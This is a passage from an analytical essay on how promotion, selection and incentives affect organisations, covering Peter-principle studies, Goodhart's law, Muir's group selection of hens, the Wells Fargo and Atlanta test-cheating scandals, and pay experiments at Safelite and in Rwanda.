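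Sales strongly predicted promotion. In an average month 0.23% of workers became managers, and doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues raised that chance by about 32%. Being the top seller in the team added a further 0.66 percentage points. But among those promoted, doubling a manager's earlier sales predicted a 6.1% decline in each subordinate's sales. With five subordinates, the combined decline is almost a third of one person's sales. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, though it is slightly larger and statistically stronger for managers who took over a team other than their own.

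This correlation doesn't prove that the firms chose badly. Mediocre sellers need some other quality to win promotion, so those who became managers may have been unusually promising. Benson and colleagues therefore compared workers who only just won promotion. When a firm promotes many people in other teams in the same month, some workers become managers who would otherwise have missed out. Among these marginal promotions, the best managers came from the bottom third of sellers and the worst from the top third. The firms were accepting less managerial promise from top sellers than from everyone else, and could have had better managers by promoting slightly fewer top sellers.

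They also estimated that if firms always promoted the team member with the best predicted value added, subordinates' sales would be about 30% higher than under the managers actually chosen. By the same estimates, those managers were slightly worse than a random pick. These figures are less secure than the comparison of marginal promotions because they rely on a statistical model of how well people who were never promoted would have managed.

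### When random promotion wins

*The Peter Principle Revisited* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2009) simulates an organisation with 160 posts on six levels, from 81 at the bottom to one at the top. Each member has a competence between 1 and 10, and recruits average 7. Members lose their jobs if their competence falls below 4 and retire at age 60, and someone from the level below fills each vacancy. The organisation's efficiency is the sum of everyone's competence, with higher posts counting for more.

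The outcome depends on how promotion affects competence. In one version, people keep their old competence to within a point. In the other, which Pluchino and colleagues call the Peter hypothesis, they draw a new competence at random, as if they had just joined. The table shows the long-run change in efficiency.

| Whom the organisation promotes | Competence carries over | Competence is drawn afresh |
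|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |

If competence doesn't carry over between posts, everyone is equally likely to do well in the higher post, so promoting on merit gains nothing there. But promoting the best person removes an excellent performer from the lower post, while promoting the worst moves a bad performer to a post where they may do better. Pluchino and colleagues concluded that an organisation which doesn't know whether competence carries over should promote at random, or promote a mix of the best and the worst, because this avoids a large loss in both cases. Their model leaves out incentives, however, and in a real firm a rule that sometimes promoted the worst performer would give people a reason to perform badly.

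A simple calculation shows how much carry-over merit needs. Let *t* be the correlation between skill in the old job and skill in the new one. Suppose that one standard deviation of skill is worth *a* to the organisation in the old job and *b* in the new one. Compared with promoting an average person, promoting someone who is *s* standard deviations above average changes the total by:

*s* × (*bt* − *a*)

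Here *bt* is the improvement in the higher post, and *a* is the loss in the lower one. Promoting the best raises the total if *t* is greater than *a*/*b*. If good management matters four times as much as good selling, the gain only equals the loss at a correlation of 0.25. If the two jobs matter equally, even a perfect correlation brings no gain. The results of Benson and colleagues are less favourable to promoting the best than either version of the simulation, because they suggest that *t* may be negative in sales. Promoting the best seller would then damage both jobs.

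If promoting on merit passes this test, it works better than promoting at random, but another rule may work better still. A firm that could observe managerial skill directly would do better to promote on that skill.

Weaker selection also does less damage when skills don't carry over. *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2011) modelled organisations where a manager's successor could come only from that manager's own subordinates. In the smallest organisation, with three subordinates per manager, the advantage of random promotion over promoting the best fell from about 8% to 4%. The best of three people is usually less exceptional than the best of a whole level, so the lower level loses less when that person is promoted. When skills did carry over, promoting at random instead of promoting the best reduced efficiency, as in the first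 model.

### What restores the advantage of merit

The losses can be far larger if bad managers reduce the output of everyone beneath them. In Sobkowicz's model of office politics, each manager multiplies the output of the people below. Three successive levels of managers who each multiply it by 1.2 raise output by 73%, while three levels at 0.8 cut it by almost half. Organisations in which skill carried over produced up to eight times as much as those in which it didn't. The multiplication accounts for much of that gap. Sobkowicz calls the model "more or less, a mathematical toy".

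He also points out that firing doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that promotes a good worker into a job she cannot do and then fires her has lost a good worker. He suggests giving candidates some of the duties of the higher post before deciding whom to promote, for example by letting them run a small group for a while, and judging them on the results, so that the firm selects for the skills the new job needs. His other suggestion is a career path that lets a brilliant engineer advance without managing anyone.

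Random promotion loses its advantage in a more detailed model. In *The Peter Principle Revisited*, Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (December 2025) gave each of 100,000 simulated employees fixed scores between 0 and 1 for technical, management, compliance and soft skills. Performance is an average of these scores, weighted differently at each job level. At the bottom level, technical skill counts for 90% and soft skills for 10%. The weight on technical skill falls to 50% at the second level and zero at the third in one version of the organisation, and to 80% and 65% in the other.

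An employee with a technical skill of 0.9, a management skill of 0.4, and 0.5 for every other skill performs at 0.86 in the bottom job. If jobs change sharply from one level to the next, her performance falls to 0.67 after one promotion and 0.45 after two. If they change gradually, it falls only to 0.81 and then to about 0.75.

As the Peter principle predicts, performance fell most after promotion when the organisation promoted on merit and the jobs changed sharply. Promoting by seniority or at random caused smaller falls, but Rajguru and colleagues report that organisations using those rules typically levelled off at a lower average performance, whether jobs changed sharply or gradually. A large drop after promotion therefore doesn't imply that another rule would work better, because someone who falls from excellent to adequate may still outperform a colleague who was mediocre all along.

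The difference from Pluchino's result probably arises because performance carries over from one level to the next. The weights imply that, among employees with random skills, the correlation between performance at neighbouring levels is never below 0.5, even where jobs change sharply. It is about 0.84 for the first promotion and falls almost to zero only across two levels, from the bottom to the third. Complete independence between performance in one job and the next is therefore an extreme assumption, and few real careers are likely to meet it at every step.

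Rajguru and colleagues also tested two remedies, and both beat promotion on merit alone where jobs changed sharply. The first returns people to their old level if their performance falls by at least 5%. The second trains people after promotion, raising a technical or management skill *C* by *C*(1 − *C*), so people of middling skill gain most. Training would raise the management skill of the employee in the example from 0.4 to 0.64, and her performance at the third level from 0.45 to 0.57. The demotion rule assumes that people return to their old job without resentment, though Rajguru and colleagues acknowledge that demotion can hurt morale.

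Earlier simulations had similar results. According to Rajguru and colleagues, Farias and others modelled employees who learn the skills their current level requires. When employees learned fast enough, promoting the best again did better than random promotion. Fetta and others added friendships and envy to Pluchino's model organisation. The Peter effect shrank, and promoting on merit could again produce the highest efficiency if competence in the new job was related to competence in the old one.

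### Why a firm might accept worse managers

Benson and colleagues caution that the firms may not have made a mistake, because the prospect of promotion also motivates people to sell. A firm that passed over its best salespeople might lose more from reduced effort than it gained from better management. On this view, promoting them is justified only if the incentive is worth at least the 30% the firms give up.

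Some of their evidence fits this explanation. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave sales less weight in promotions. So did firms that paid more of their wages as commission and bonuses, and so had another way to motivate people. When a firm promoted someone with lower sales, teammates who had outsold that person were 23 percentage points less likely to still be with the firm a year later than comparable colleagues who had not. Promotion rules therefore also affect who stays, and a firm that promoted purely on managerial promise would get better managers but might gradually lose its best salespeople.

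None of this establishes that the incentive is worth 30% of subordinates' sales. Firms can understand a trade-off and still misjudge it, and Benson and colleagues have no data on how much less people would sell under another rule. But the incentive argument explains why a firm might keep using a measure that predicts management badly. The number of colleagues with whom a worker shared sales seemed to predict good management, but workers could inflate that number more easily than sales revenue, by adding a friend's name to a sale.

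In a shorter article under the same title, Benson and colleagues mention that separate career ladders for engineers and managers can reduce the conflict. Technical companies such as Microsoft and IBM have long had them, so they can promote an excellent engineer without making her a manager.

### Scores won at colleagues' expense

Even without promotion, individual scores can be a poor guide to the total. A salesperson's own sales count leaves out the leads she passed on and doesn't show which clients she took from colleagues. In Benson and colleagues' data, firms were more likely to promote "lone wolves", who shared no sales with anyone, than collaborators with the same sales. The lone wolves also seemed to make worse managers, though this result was not statistically robust. Promotion contests encourage deliberate sabotage, but a lasting trait, such as a habit of taking any client within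 reach, can do the same harm, and selection can spread that trait.

The Price equation can separate the two directions in which selection pulls here. For teams of equal size, and newcomers who copy their models exactly, it becomes:

change in the average trait = covariance between teams + average covariance within teams

The first term compares each team's average success with its average level of the trait. The second compares members of the same team with one another. Both terms measure success relative to the average for the whole firm.

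Suppose a firm has two teams of ten, and everyone would normally sign 100 contracts. Anyone who poaches clients signs 20 more, but each of their nine teammates signs 4 fewer, so each poacher loses the firm 16 contracts overall. One team has two poachers and the other has eight.

| | Team with two poachers | Team with eight poachers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed by each poacher | 116 | 92 |
| Contracts signed by each other member | 92 | 68 |
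| Team average | 96.8 | 87.2 |

The team with fewer poachers does better, so the first term is negative (−0.016). Within each team, however, poachers sign 24 more contracts than their colleagues, so the second term is positive (+0.042). If a new generation of recruits copies the present staff in proportion to the contracts each signed, the share of poachers rises from 50% to 52.6%. If the firm keeps selecting better scorers in this way until everyone poaches, its total will fall, and each person will sign 84 contracts when they could all have signed 100.

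### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders have faced this problem because hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen's egg count may therefore depend partly on what she does to her cage-mates. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, according to how the group did.

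Between the second and third generations, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% to about 9%, and eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Such a sudden change may have had other causes too. Muir's unselected hens lived in single cages, so they could not be used to check whether conditions in the shared cages had also improved.

In related work with James Craig, Muir compared his birds, which he had selected by the performance of whole cages, with a commercial strain that breeders had selected on individual performance. In shared cages, with beaks untrimmed, the commercial hens died at a much higher rate than Muir's, which could live together and lay. The strains had different ancestors, however, so the method of selection may not explain the whole difference.

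Muir (2005) ran a cleaner test in a later experiment with Japanese quail, breeding two lines for body weight. In one line he selected birds only for the estimated effect of their genes on their own weight, and in the other he also counted the effect on their pen-mates' weight. Over 23 cycles, the second line gained about half a gram per cycle. The first gained nothing, and more of its birds died as the experiment went on.

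Keeping families together probably made selection between cages of hens more effective. Relatives resemble one another, so the cages might differ more, with one mostly aggressive and the next mostly peaceful. In the poaching example, if one team were all poachers and the other had none, nobody could gain by poaching from a more honest teammate. The second term would be zero, and the share of poachers would fall from 50% to 45.7% even if recruits copied individuals.

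### Selection inside the firm against selection of firms

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1994 essay, *How Individual and Face-to-Face Group Selection Undermine Firm Selection in Organizational Evolution*, that selection acts inside firms as well as between them. He was objecting to arguments like Milton Friedman's, which rely on competition between firms. Inside a firm, individuals compete for posts, and small groups of people who see each other every day protect their own members. A habit that helps someone's career, or helps a department hide its mistakes, can spread through a firm while making the firm less likely to survive.

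Campbell contrasted people with social insects. Most worker ants do not reproduce, so they have little to gain by outdoing their nest-mates, but employees compete for advancement with the people they have to cooperate with. Selection within a firm is also likely to be faster than selection between firms, because a firm makes promotions every year, while its competitors may need a decade to put it out of business.

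His argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the effect is in any real company. It also applies only where the traits that help people win inside the firm harm the firm itself. If salespeople work in separate territories and cannot affect one another's sales, selecting the best individuals raises the firm's total. Owners can also change the rules of internal competition, much as Muir did for his hens, and competition between firms may favour owners who do.

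Selecting teams works only if members have no way to get ahead of their own teammates. If everyone's prospects in the poaching example depended only on the team's average, the second term would be zero, and the share of poachers would fall from 50% to 48.4%. If the firm picked the best team and then promoted its top seller, it would be selecting within the team again and would probably promote a poacher.

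Selecting teams also works only if the teams differ from one another. When a firm forms teams of ten at random, only about a tenth of the variation in poaching is between teams, and the rest is within them. If success stays proportional to the count, selecting such teams reduces poaching only about a twelfth as fast as selecting individuals increases it. Grouping similar people together would reduce poaching faster, as it did for the hens, but a manager who can identify the poachers has simpler remedies.

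Selecting successful teams also helps only if whatever made them successful lasts after the selection. Muir bred from whole families, whose daughters resembled them. A sales firm would have to keep good teams together or let them train the newcomers, because a team's success may depend on how its members work together and disappear when the firm splits them up.

Finally, the harm must stay inside the team. If poachers take clients from other teams, their own team's average rises, and selecting teams will spread poaching just as selecting individuals did. Campbell's concern about small groups applies here, because a close-knit team may be honest with its own members but ruthless towards other departments. To discourage that, the firm would have to judge people on the results of a larger unit that includes both the team and the departments it harms, and it has fewer such units to compare.

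## What happens to the goal behind the number?

Poachers raise their own counts by lowering their colleagues'. A salesperson can also raise their count without hurting any colleague, by signing contracts that are worth nothing to the firm. The total then rises too, so even an owner who watches the total will think things are going well.

### Contribution plus gaming

Each salesperson's lasting score can be split into two parts:

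score = contribution + gaming

Contribution covers the contracts that serve the intended goal, and gaming covers the rest. The firm sees only the sum. When it picks high scorers, each part rises in proportion to its covariance with the sum:

gain in contribution = *i* × covariance(contribution, score) / standard deviation of the score

Here *i* is the average score of the people picked, in standard deviations above the overall average. If the top 10% are picked, *i* is about 1.75. The gain in gaming follows the same formula, with gaming in place of contribution.

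The covariance of contribution with the score is the variance of contribution plus its covariance with gaming. If contribution and gaming are unrelated and have equal spreads, they have the same covariance with the score, so half the gain comes from gaming, whether or not luck also affects the scores.

The table shows the results when a firm promotes the top 10% of its salespeople, contribution has a spread of 10 contracts and luck plays no part. The last three columns compare those promoted with the average salesperson, in contracts (rounded).

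| Spread of gaming | Correlation with contribution | Score | Contribution | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +20 | +16 | +4 |
| 10 | 0 | +25 | +12 | +12 |
| 20 | 0 | +39 | +8 | +31 |
| 20 | −0.5 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| 20 | −0.7 | +26 | −5 | +31 |

The row with the largest rise in the score shows half the gain in contribution of the row with the smallest rise. In the last row, the score rises while contribution falls. As with office politics, this happens only when the correlation is below a threshold. Here, the correlation between contribution and gaming must be below minus the spread of contribution divided by the spread of gaming. A negative correlation is plausible where both take time, since faking paperwork leaves less time for customers, though energetic people may do more of both.

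### When harder selection makes things worse

If contribution and gaming are normally distributed, promoting a smaller, more exceptional group raises both in the same ratio, so a stricter firm still gets better people. This can fail if a few people game on a much larger scale than anyone else.

Suppose 10 of the firm's 1,000 salespeople each invent 60 contracts a year and nobody else games the number. The fakers are otherwise ordinary, and contribution again has a spread of 10.

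| Share promoted | Fakers among those promoted | Their contribution above average | The same if nobody faked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16 | 18 |
| 5% | 20% | 17 | 21 |
| 2% | 50% | 13 | 24 |
| 1% | 99% | 1 | 27 |

Promoting the top 5% gives slightly better managers than promoting the top 10%. Stricter cutoffs than that give worse managers, and the top 1% contribute hardly more than people picked at random.

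In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa work out when this happens in general, treating a score as true value plus an independent error, which here is gaming. Extreme values become rare so quickly in a normal distribution that fewer than 1% of those at least four standard deviations above average reach five. If both parts are normally distributed, a very high score therefore most likely combines fairly high true value with a fair amount of gaming. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the long-tailed luck that Denrell and colleagues simulated, one enormous value is likelier than two large ones, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either true value or gaming.

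If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, raising the bar for selection at first increases the average value of those selected, then brings it back down to the overall average. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential distribution's, the average value of those selected keeps rising without limit as the bar rises. If the value has the much heavier tail, nearly all the gain is in value.

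The case that Thomas and Kwa call catastrophic only returns the firm to where it would be without selection, and nothing worse can happen under their assumption of independence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

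The essay's other main assumption is that optimising means picking high scorers from whatever already exists. Thomas and Kwa, who are writing about AI, consider this a strong assumption in that setting, but it describes a promotion committee fairly well. The independence assumption is harder to defend. One commenter pointed out that smiles are normally a sign of happy people, but would mean nothing in a world full of lifelike dolls. The measure fails there because conditions have changed, not because of random error.

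When errors depend on people's true value, they can limit what selection achieves even if every distribution is normal. A comment under the essay gives the example of errors that are large for people of ordinary value and zero for everyone else. In the sales firm, the best sellers might never game the measure because they don't need to. If gaming among ordinary sellers has twice the spread of contribution, those sellers fill almost all the places at the very top of the ranking. The average contribution of those selected then never exceeds one standard deviation above the mean, however high the cutoff.

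These results apply to extremely high thresholds, but the strictest rule a firm of 1,000 people can use is to pick its single highest scorer. In practice, the outcome depends on whether large-scale gamers are common enough to reach the top of the list, and in the table only ten were needed.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The simulated laboratories illustrated Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the more familiar wording about measures and targets to Strathern in 1997, and gives the example of a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

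Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

- **Regressional:** the measure differs from the goal, so picking on the measure also picks up the difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. A customer's second contract may meet a real need when the tenth does not.
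- **Causal:** the measure goes with the goal without causing it. Satisfied customers may sign more contracts, but getting a customer to sign another one doesn't satisfy her.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as the rat catchers did.

The regressional kind is the easiest to allow for. If contribution and gaming vary equally across people and are unrelated, someone who scores 20 above average probably contributes 10 above average. A firm that knows this won't expect too much of its high scorers, but it can't tell which of them are gaming the measure.

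Selection alone can produce the regressional Goodhart effect, which requires only that people already differ. It can also produce the extremal kind if the people it favours push the measure beyond its usual range. The adversarial kind normally comes from incentives, but selection can cause it by filling the firm with people who would exploit a measure under any rule.

### The same trouble from incentives

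Economists have mostly studied what incentives do to the goal behind the number. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and that a bonus on a task the firm can measure draws effort away from one it can't.

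A salesperson on a fixed salary may be willing to work 40 hours a week and not mind how she divides them between finding customers and looking after existing ones. Even a small bonus per contract then gives her a reason to spend all 40 hours finding customers. *Kevin Bryan on Bengt Holmstrom* (2016) gives two remedies: pay a plain salary, as for teachers when a bonus could depend only on test scores, or give the two tasks to different people. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, similarly concludes that firms narrow jobs to limit gaming, and have less need to do so when moral standards motivate their workers.

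The two versions call for different remedies. In the multitask model, the same people change how they spend their time, and a plain salary removes their reason to do so. But if the firm still fires and promotes people on the count, a salary leaves the filter in place. Salespeople who have always neglected existing customers will keep getting promoted, even if nobody earns more for signing a contract.

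### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, judged its branch staff by how many accounts, cards and other products they sold. After a scandal over accounts that customers had never asked for, the bank's independent directors published their findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Senior managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, raised sales goals almost every year. People there called the goals 50/50 plans because the leadership expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank ranked employees against one another on these goals, and the results affected their bonuses and chances of promotion.

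Its rule for dismissals is less clear. Witnesses told the directors that some employees lost their jobs or had to change roles because they missed sales goals, but the investigation did not establish how many. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, found in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) that a missed goal could contribute to a dismissal if it wasn't the only or main reason. The decision concerned Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's chief risk officer, who had told examiners that nobody lost a job over sales goals. She denied that misconduct was widespread. According to RegReport's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025), a consent order in November 2025 essentially replaced the decision's penalties.

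The best estimate available to the OCC was that employees opened about 1.9 million unauthorised accounts between 2013 and 2016. Just over a million of these involved "simulated funding", in which staff moved a customer's money into a new account without permission to make it look as if the customer was using the account. The estimate leaves out several other practices, such as telling customers that a product was available only in a package.

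A milder sign of trouble was that the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. This looks like the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since most people need only a few accounts. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24, whereas Russ Anderson herself wrote in a 2013 email that her family needed only the four it had.

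The bank had fired about 5,300 people for gaming by September 2016, and the directors put the rate at about 1% of the division's workforce a year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the 1% figure as good news because it seemed to show that nearly everyone behaved well. The directors objected that it counted only the people the bank had caught.

Annual turnover was much higher than this 1%, at between 30% and 41% from 2011 to 2015. With so many people leaving, the workforce could have changed quickly even if scrupulous staff were only slightly more likely to leave. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, testified that he believed the goals were raising turnover. In a 2012 letter quoted in the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, an employee complained that managers put people on written notice for refusing to open fake accounts. But the turnover figures don't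 separate people who left because of such pressure from those who found a better job.

Promotion is better documented. Witnesses consistently told the directors that promotions at all levels regularly depended on sales, though not exclusively or in every region. Bankers who sold a lot became managers while still inexperienced, and they had learned that sales were what counted.

The promoted staff also took their methods with them. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as something that came with an account. The head of the Arizona region, Pam Conboy, took it from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years. Witnesses said she used sound management as well as intense pressure, and that she or some of her subordinates encouraged the sale of duplicate accounts. The bank deliberately passed on her techniques by sending other regional leaders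 to study them.

Gaming may also have led to more gaming. Each year's goals assumed growth on the year before, so accounts that nobody wanted would have raised the next year's goals for everyone, including people who sold honestly.

Much of the behaviour was nevertheless a response to pressure. Every January the bank ran a campaign with higher daily targets, and in every year from 2008 customers funded a smaller share of accounts in January than in the average month. Selection cannot explain that dip, because the workforce doesn't change in January and change back in February. The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left over misconduct. Most of these employees had admitted it, and they often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. A 2004 internal report, which the OCC quotes in its charges, had already found that nearly all the employees it examined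 gamed their sales to keep their jobs.

### Atlanta's test scores

In Atlanta's public schools, the measured objective was pupils' scores on a Georgia state test, and the intended goal was presumably for pupils to learn. Scores rose for years, and the rise was widely praised. In 2011, three special investigators reported finding cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, according to extracts in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. They also reported organised misconduct as far back as 2001.

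According to the summary by the Office of Governor Nathan Deal (2011), 178 teachers and principals cheated, and 82 of them confessed. The total includes 38 principals, some of whom the investigators blamed because they should have known about the cheating in their schools.

The investigators described "a culture of fear and a conspiracy of silence", according to Courthouse News. One teacher told them she had cheated because she feared retaliation if she didn't, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported. She had adapted to the pressure, so her case is not evidence that the district had selected dishonest teachers.

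Selection may have contributed to the cheating along with fear. A principal whose school cheated had higher scores than an honest principal with similar pupils, and so a safer job. If a district judges teachers by improvement, one year's cheating also raises the starting point for the next teacher, who may not be able to match it honestly. But the totals cover only people who were still working in the schools, and nobody can say how much selection contributed without knowing how many honest teachers and principals had left or lost their jobs over low scores.

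Both cases therefore mix selection with fear. Selection is easier to see at Wells Fargo, where the record shows that the bank promoted high sellers and copied their methods. The Atlanta findings mainly show how people act when they are afraid.

### What limits gaming

Audits work best when the people they check don't control the evidence. In Atlanta, a state office noticed a suspicious number of erasures on the answer sheets. In an account published by the law firm Balch & Bingham (2012), Michael Bowers, one of the investigators, credits the office's director with uncovering the scandal and says the city's board of education had exercised little oversight.

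At Wells Fargo, the team that looked for misconduct belonged to the division it was checking. When it followed up a complaint by phone, it spoke to at most five customers and generally passed the case on only if three confirmed the problem. In 2014 it referred 693 of nearly 11,000 allegations for full investigation. Many of the others may have been unfounded, but the procedure would have missed anyone who cheated only some of the time. The OCC also found that the division's audit director had failed to stay professionally independent of it.

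A firm with few auditors should have them check the highest scorers first. In the example with ten fakers, checking the top ten scorers would catch nearly all the fakers and stop the firm from promoting the people who do most to make strict selection backfire.

Judging people on several measures also helps, provided that they can't game them all together. If a firm averages *n* measures, and gaming on each is unrelated to gaming on the others but varies as much between people as contribution does, contribution's share of the gain rises from a half to *n*/(*n* + 1). That is two thirds with two measures and 80% with four. If the same people game every measure equally, the share stays at a half.

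Wells Fargo's experience was closer to the second case. From 2010 it could cut district managers' bonuses if customers funded too few of their new accounts, and some employees said they had moved customers' money around because of such quality checks. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey unhappy customers. One branch manager's instructions led to the deletion of at least 192 phone numbers. Conboy told a subordinate to stay above the minimum funding rate of 87.5% but not to aim for 100%, because that would reduce sales.

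Penalties limit gaming only if they make it more likely to get someone fired than honesty is. Suppose a weak salesperson has a 40% chance of finishing among the 100 whom the firm fires. He could cut that to 10% by inventing contracts, but the firm will also fire him if an audit catches him. If audits catch one faker in 20 each year, his total risk of losing the job is about 15%, so faking is much safer. Honesty becomes safer only when audits catch more than a third of fakers. A strong salesperson, who has a 1% chance of being fired if honest, is better off honest once the risk of being caught exceeds 1%.

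The same threshold applies even if nobody calculates anything. Weak sellers who fake out of habit will outlast honest weak sellers until audits catch more than a third of the fakers. If dismissal is already the worst that can happen to a career, harsher punishment doesn't change this, so the firm has to catch more fakers. Similarly, in the simulated laboratories, heavy fines for false findings did little while the most successful careless labs went uncaught.

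Penalties also have to reach the people who were promoted for doing well on the measure. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine Wells Fargo employees above the level of branch manager left because of an investigation into sales misconduct. The bank was dismissing branch employees for gaming the sales goals while it promoted managers based on the sales of the branches below them. It fired Conboy and another regional leader in February 2017, after abolishing the sales goals.

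## How much of the effect in real organisations is selection and how much is incentive?

Separating the effect of selection from that of incentives takes unusually detailed records or an experiment, so the Wells Fargo and Atlanta cases can't settle the question. The best evidence comes from schools and from a company that installs car windows.

In many workplaces, workers differ in ways that selection can act on. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025), a review of recent personnel research, discusses evidence that people in the same role differ substantially in productivity and that the differences persist.

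### Ways to tell the two apart

One way to separate incentive from selection is to follow the same people while a rule changes. If the sales firm introduces its firing rule in January, and the people employed both before and after sign 8% more contracts, a change of staff cannot explain that increase. Any further rise in the firm's average came from changes in staff or from something else that changed at the same time.

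This comparison can mislead when the rule decides who remains. In the earlier example, the firm fired 100 people who averaged 60 contracts, so the 900 who stayed had averaged about 104. If half of the differences between people are due to luck, those 900 would average only about 102 the next year even if they worked exactly as before, so comparing them with their own past would understate any extra effort.

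Another approach is to compare the people who leave with those who replace them in the same job and under the same rule. Luck distorts this comparison too, because people who left after a bad year might have recovered had they stayed, which makes their replacements look better than they are. Inexperience makes the replacements look worse, since recruits usually improve after their first year.

The cleanest way to separate selection from incentive is to recruit people under one contract and employ some of them under another. Suppose a firm advertises jobs on commission in Leeds and jobs on a fixed salary in Bristol, then assigns everyone to commission or salary at random after hiring. Any difference in performance between Leeds recruits on commission and Leeds recruits on salary is the effect of pay on behaviour. The firm can also measure the effect of who applied by comparing Leeds and Bristol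 recruits on the same type of pay, if recruits from the two cities are otherwise alike.

None of these designs separates deliberate effort from reinforcement, so the "incentive effects" below include both.

### Safelite's window fitters

Safelite, the American car-glass company, moved its fitters from hourly pay to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. Under piece rates, they earned about $20 for each window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear's 1996 working paper covers 3,707 fitters over 19 months. Because the company made the change gradually, he could observe most of them under both systems.

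Lazear measured output on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for the month and year, log output was 0.36 higher under piece rates, which is an increase of about 43%. When he compared each fitter's own output under the two systems, the difference fell to 0.20, or about 22%. The working paper reports these log differences as 36% and 20%, which probably explains most of the gap between its 36% and the 44% that Lazear later published.

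On the logarithmic scale, five ninths of the gain came from the same people producing more. Selection might explain the other four ninths, a rise of about 17%. That share may include other things, because the company did not choose at random whom to move first but began in areas with lower wages. The estimate is too high if fitters there were unusually fast, and too low if they were unusually slow.

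Turnover records also support a selection effect. About 3.5% of fitters left in an average month, or roughly a third over a year, so the workforce could change quickly. Piece rates raised the monthly departure rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Productive fitters were less likely to leave than others even before piece rates, and the difference widened under them.

The evidence that the change attracted abler recruits is weaker. Fitters who joined after it installed 3.00 windows a day, compared with 3.17 for longer-serving colleagues on the same pay. Lazear argues that the newcomers were probably abler, because his estimates imply that a year's experience on piece rates raises output by far more than this 5% gap. But he notes that part of the apparent benefit of experience may come from slow fitters leaving.

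Selection, by contrast, explained almost all of the fall in sick leave. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the change, but hardly fell at all when Lazear compared each fitter with his or her own record. People who often took sick leave had gone, and people who seldom took it had replaced them. Only a small part of the workforce qualified for sick pay, but the result shows that the same reform can affect one measure mainly through behaviour and another mainly through selection.

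Safelite's piece rates changed the workforce mostly by giving fast fitters a reason to join or stay, rather than through a firing rule, although Lazear thinks the company may also have become less patient with people who kept needing the pay guarantee. Safelite's success may not carry over to other firms. Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* describes research by Georgiadis and a colleague suggesting that steeper incentives do not always attract more skilled workers.

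### Two contracts in Rwanda

For *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) worked with the Rwandan government to recruit primary school teachers for 2016 under one contract and employ them under another. One contract paid a bonus of about 15% of annual salary to the best-performing fifth of teachers in a district. The other paid every teacher a fifth of that amount, so both cost the same on average. Half of a teacher's performance score came from pupils' learning and half from attendance, lesson planning and observed teaching.

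The researchers first randomly assigned 18 local job markets to different job adverts. Seven advertised performance pay, seven fixed pay and four a mixture. Once the new teachers had their posts, the researchers reassigned the contracts by school, giving performance pay to 85 schools and fixed pay to 79, so some teachers who had applied for fixed pay now worked for performance pay, and vice versa. A bonus for staying the year ensured that nobody lost money through the switch, and nobody turned down the new contract.

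In the second year, pupils whose teachers worked under performance pay learned 0.16 standard deviations more than pupils whose teachers had fixed pay, regardless of which contract the teachers had applied for. Attendance rose by 8 percentage points, which probably contributed. Teachers who had applied for performance pay raised learning by a further 0.04 standard deviations, regardless of which contract they worked under. Selection therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total gain of 0.20.

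The estimate that selection accounts for a fifth of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the selection effect runs from −0.05 to 0.16, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the estimated incentive effect. In the first year the estimate was slightly negative. A gain of 0.04 would still matter if real, because it would move a median teacher recruited on fixed pay to the 73rd percentile of that group, based on the study's estimates of how much each teacher adds to learning.

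The advertisements had no detectable effect on applicants' exam results from training college, but they did affect a trait that the bonus did not measure. Each recruit received 2,000 francs to keep or spend on school supplies for pupils. Those who had applied for performance pay gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller than the other recruits did, although their pupils learned at least as much.

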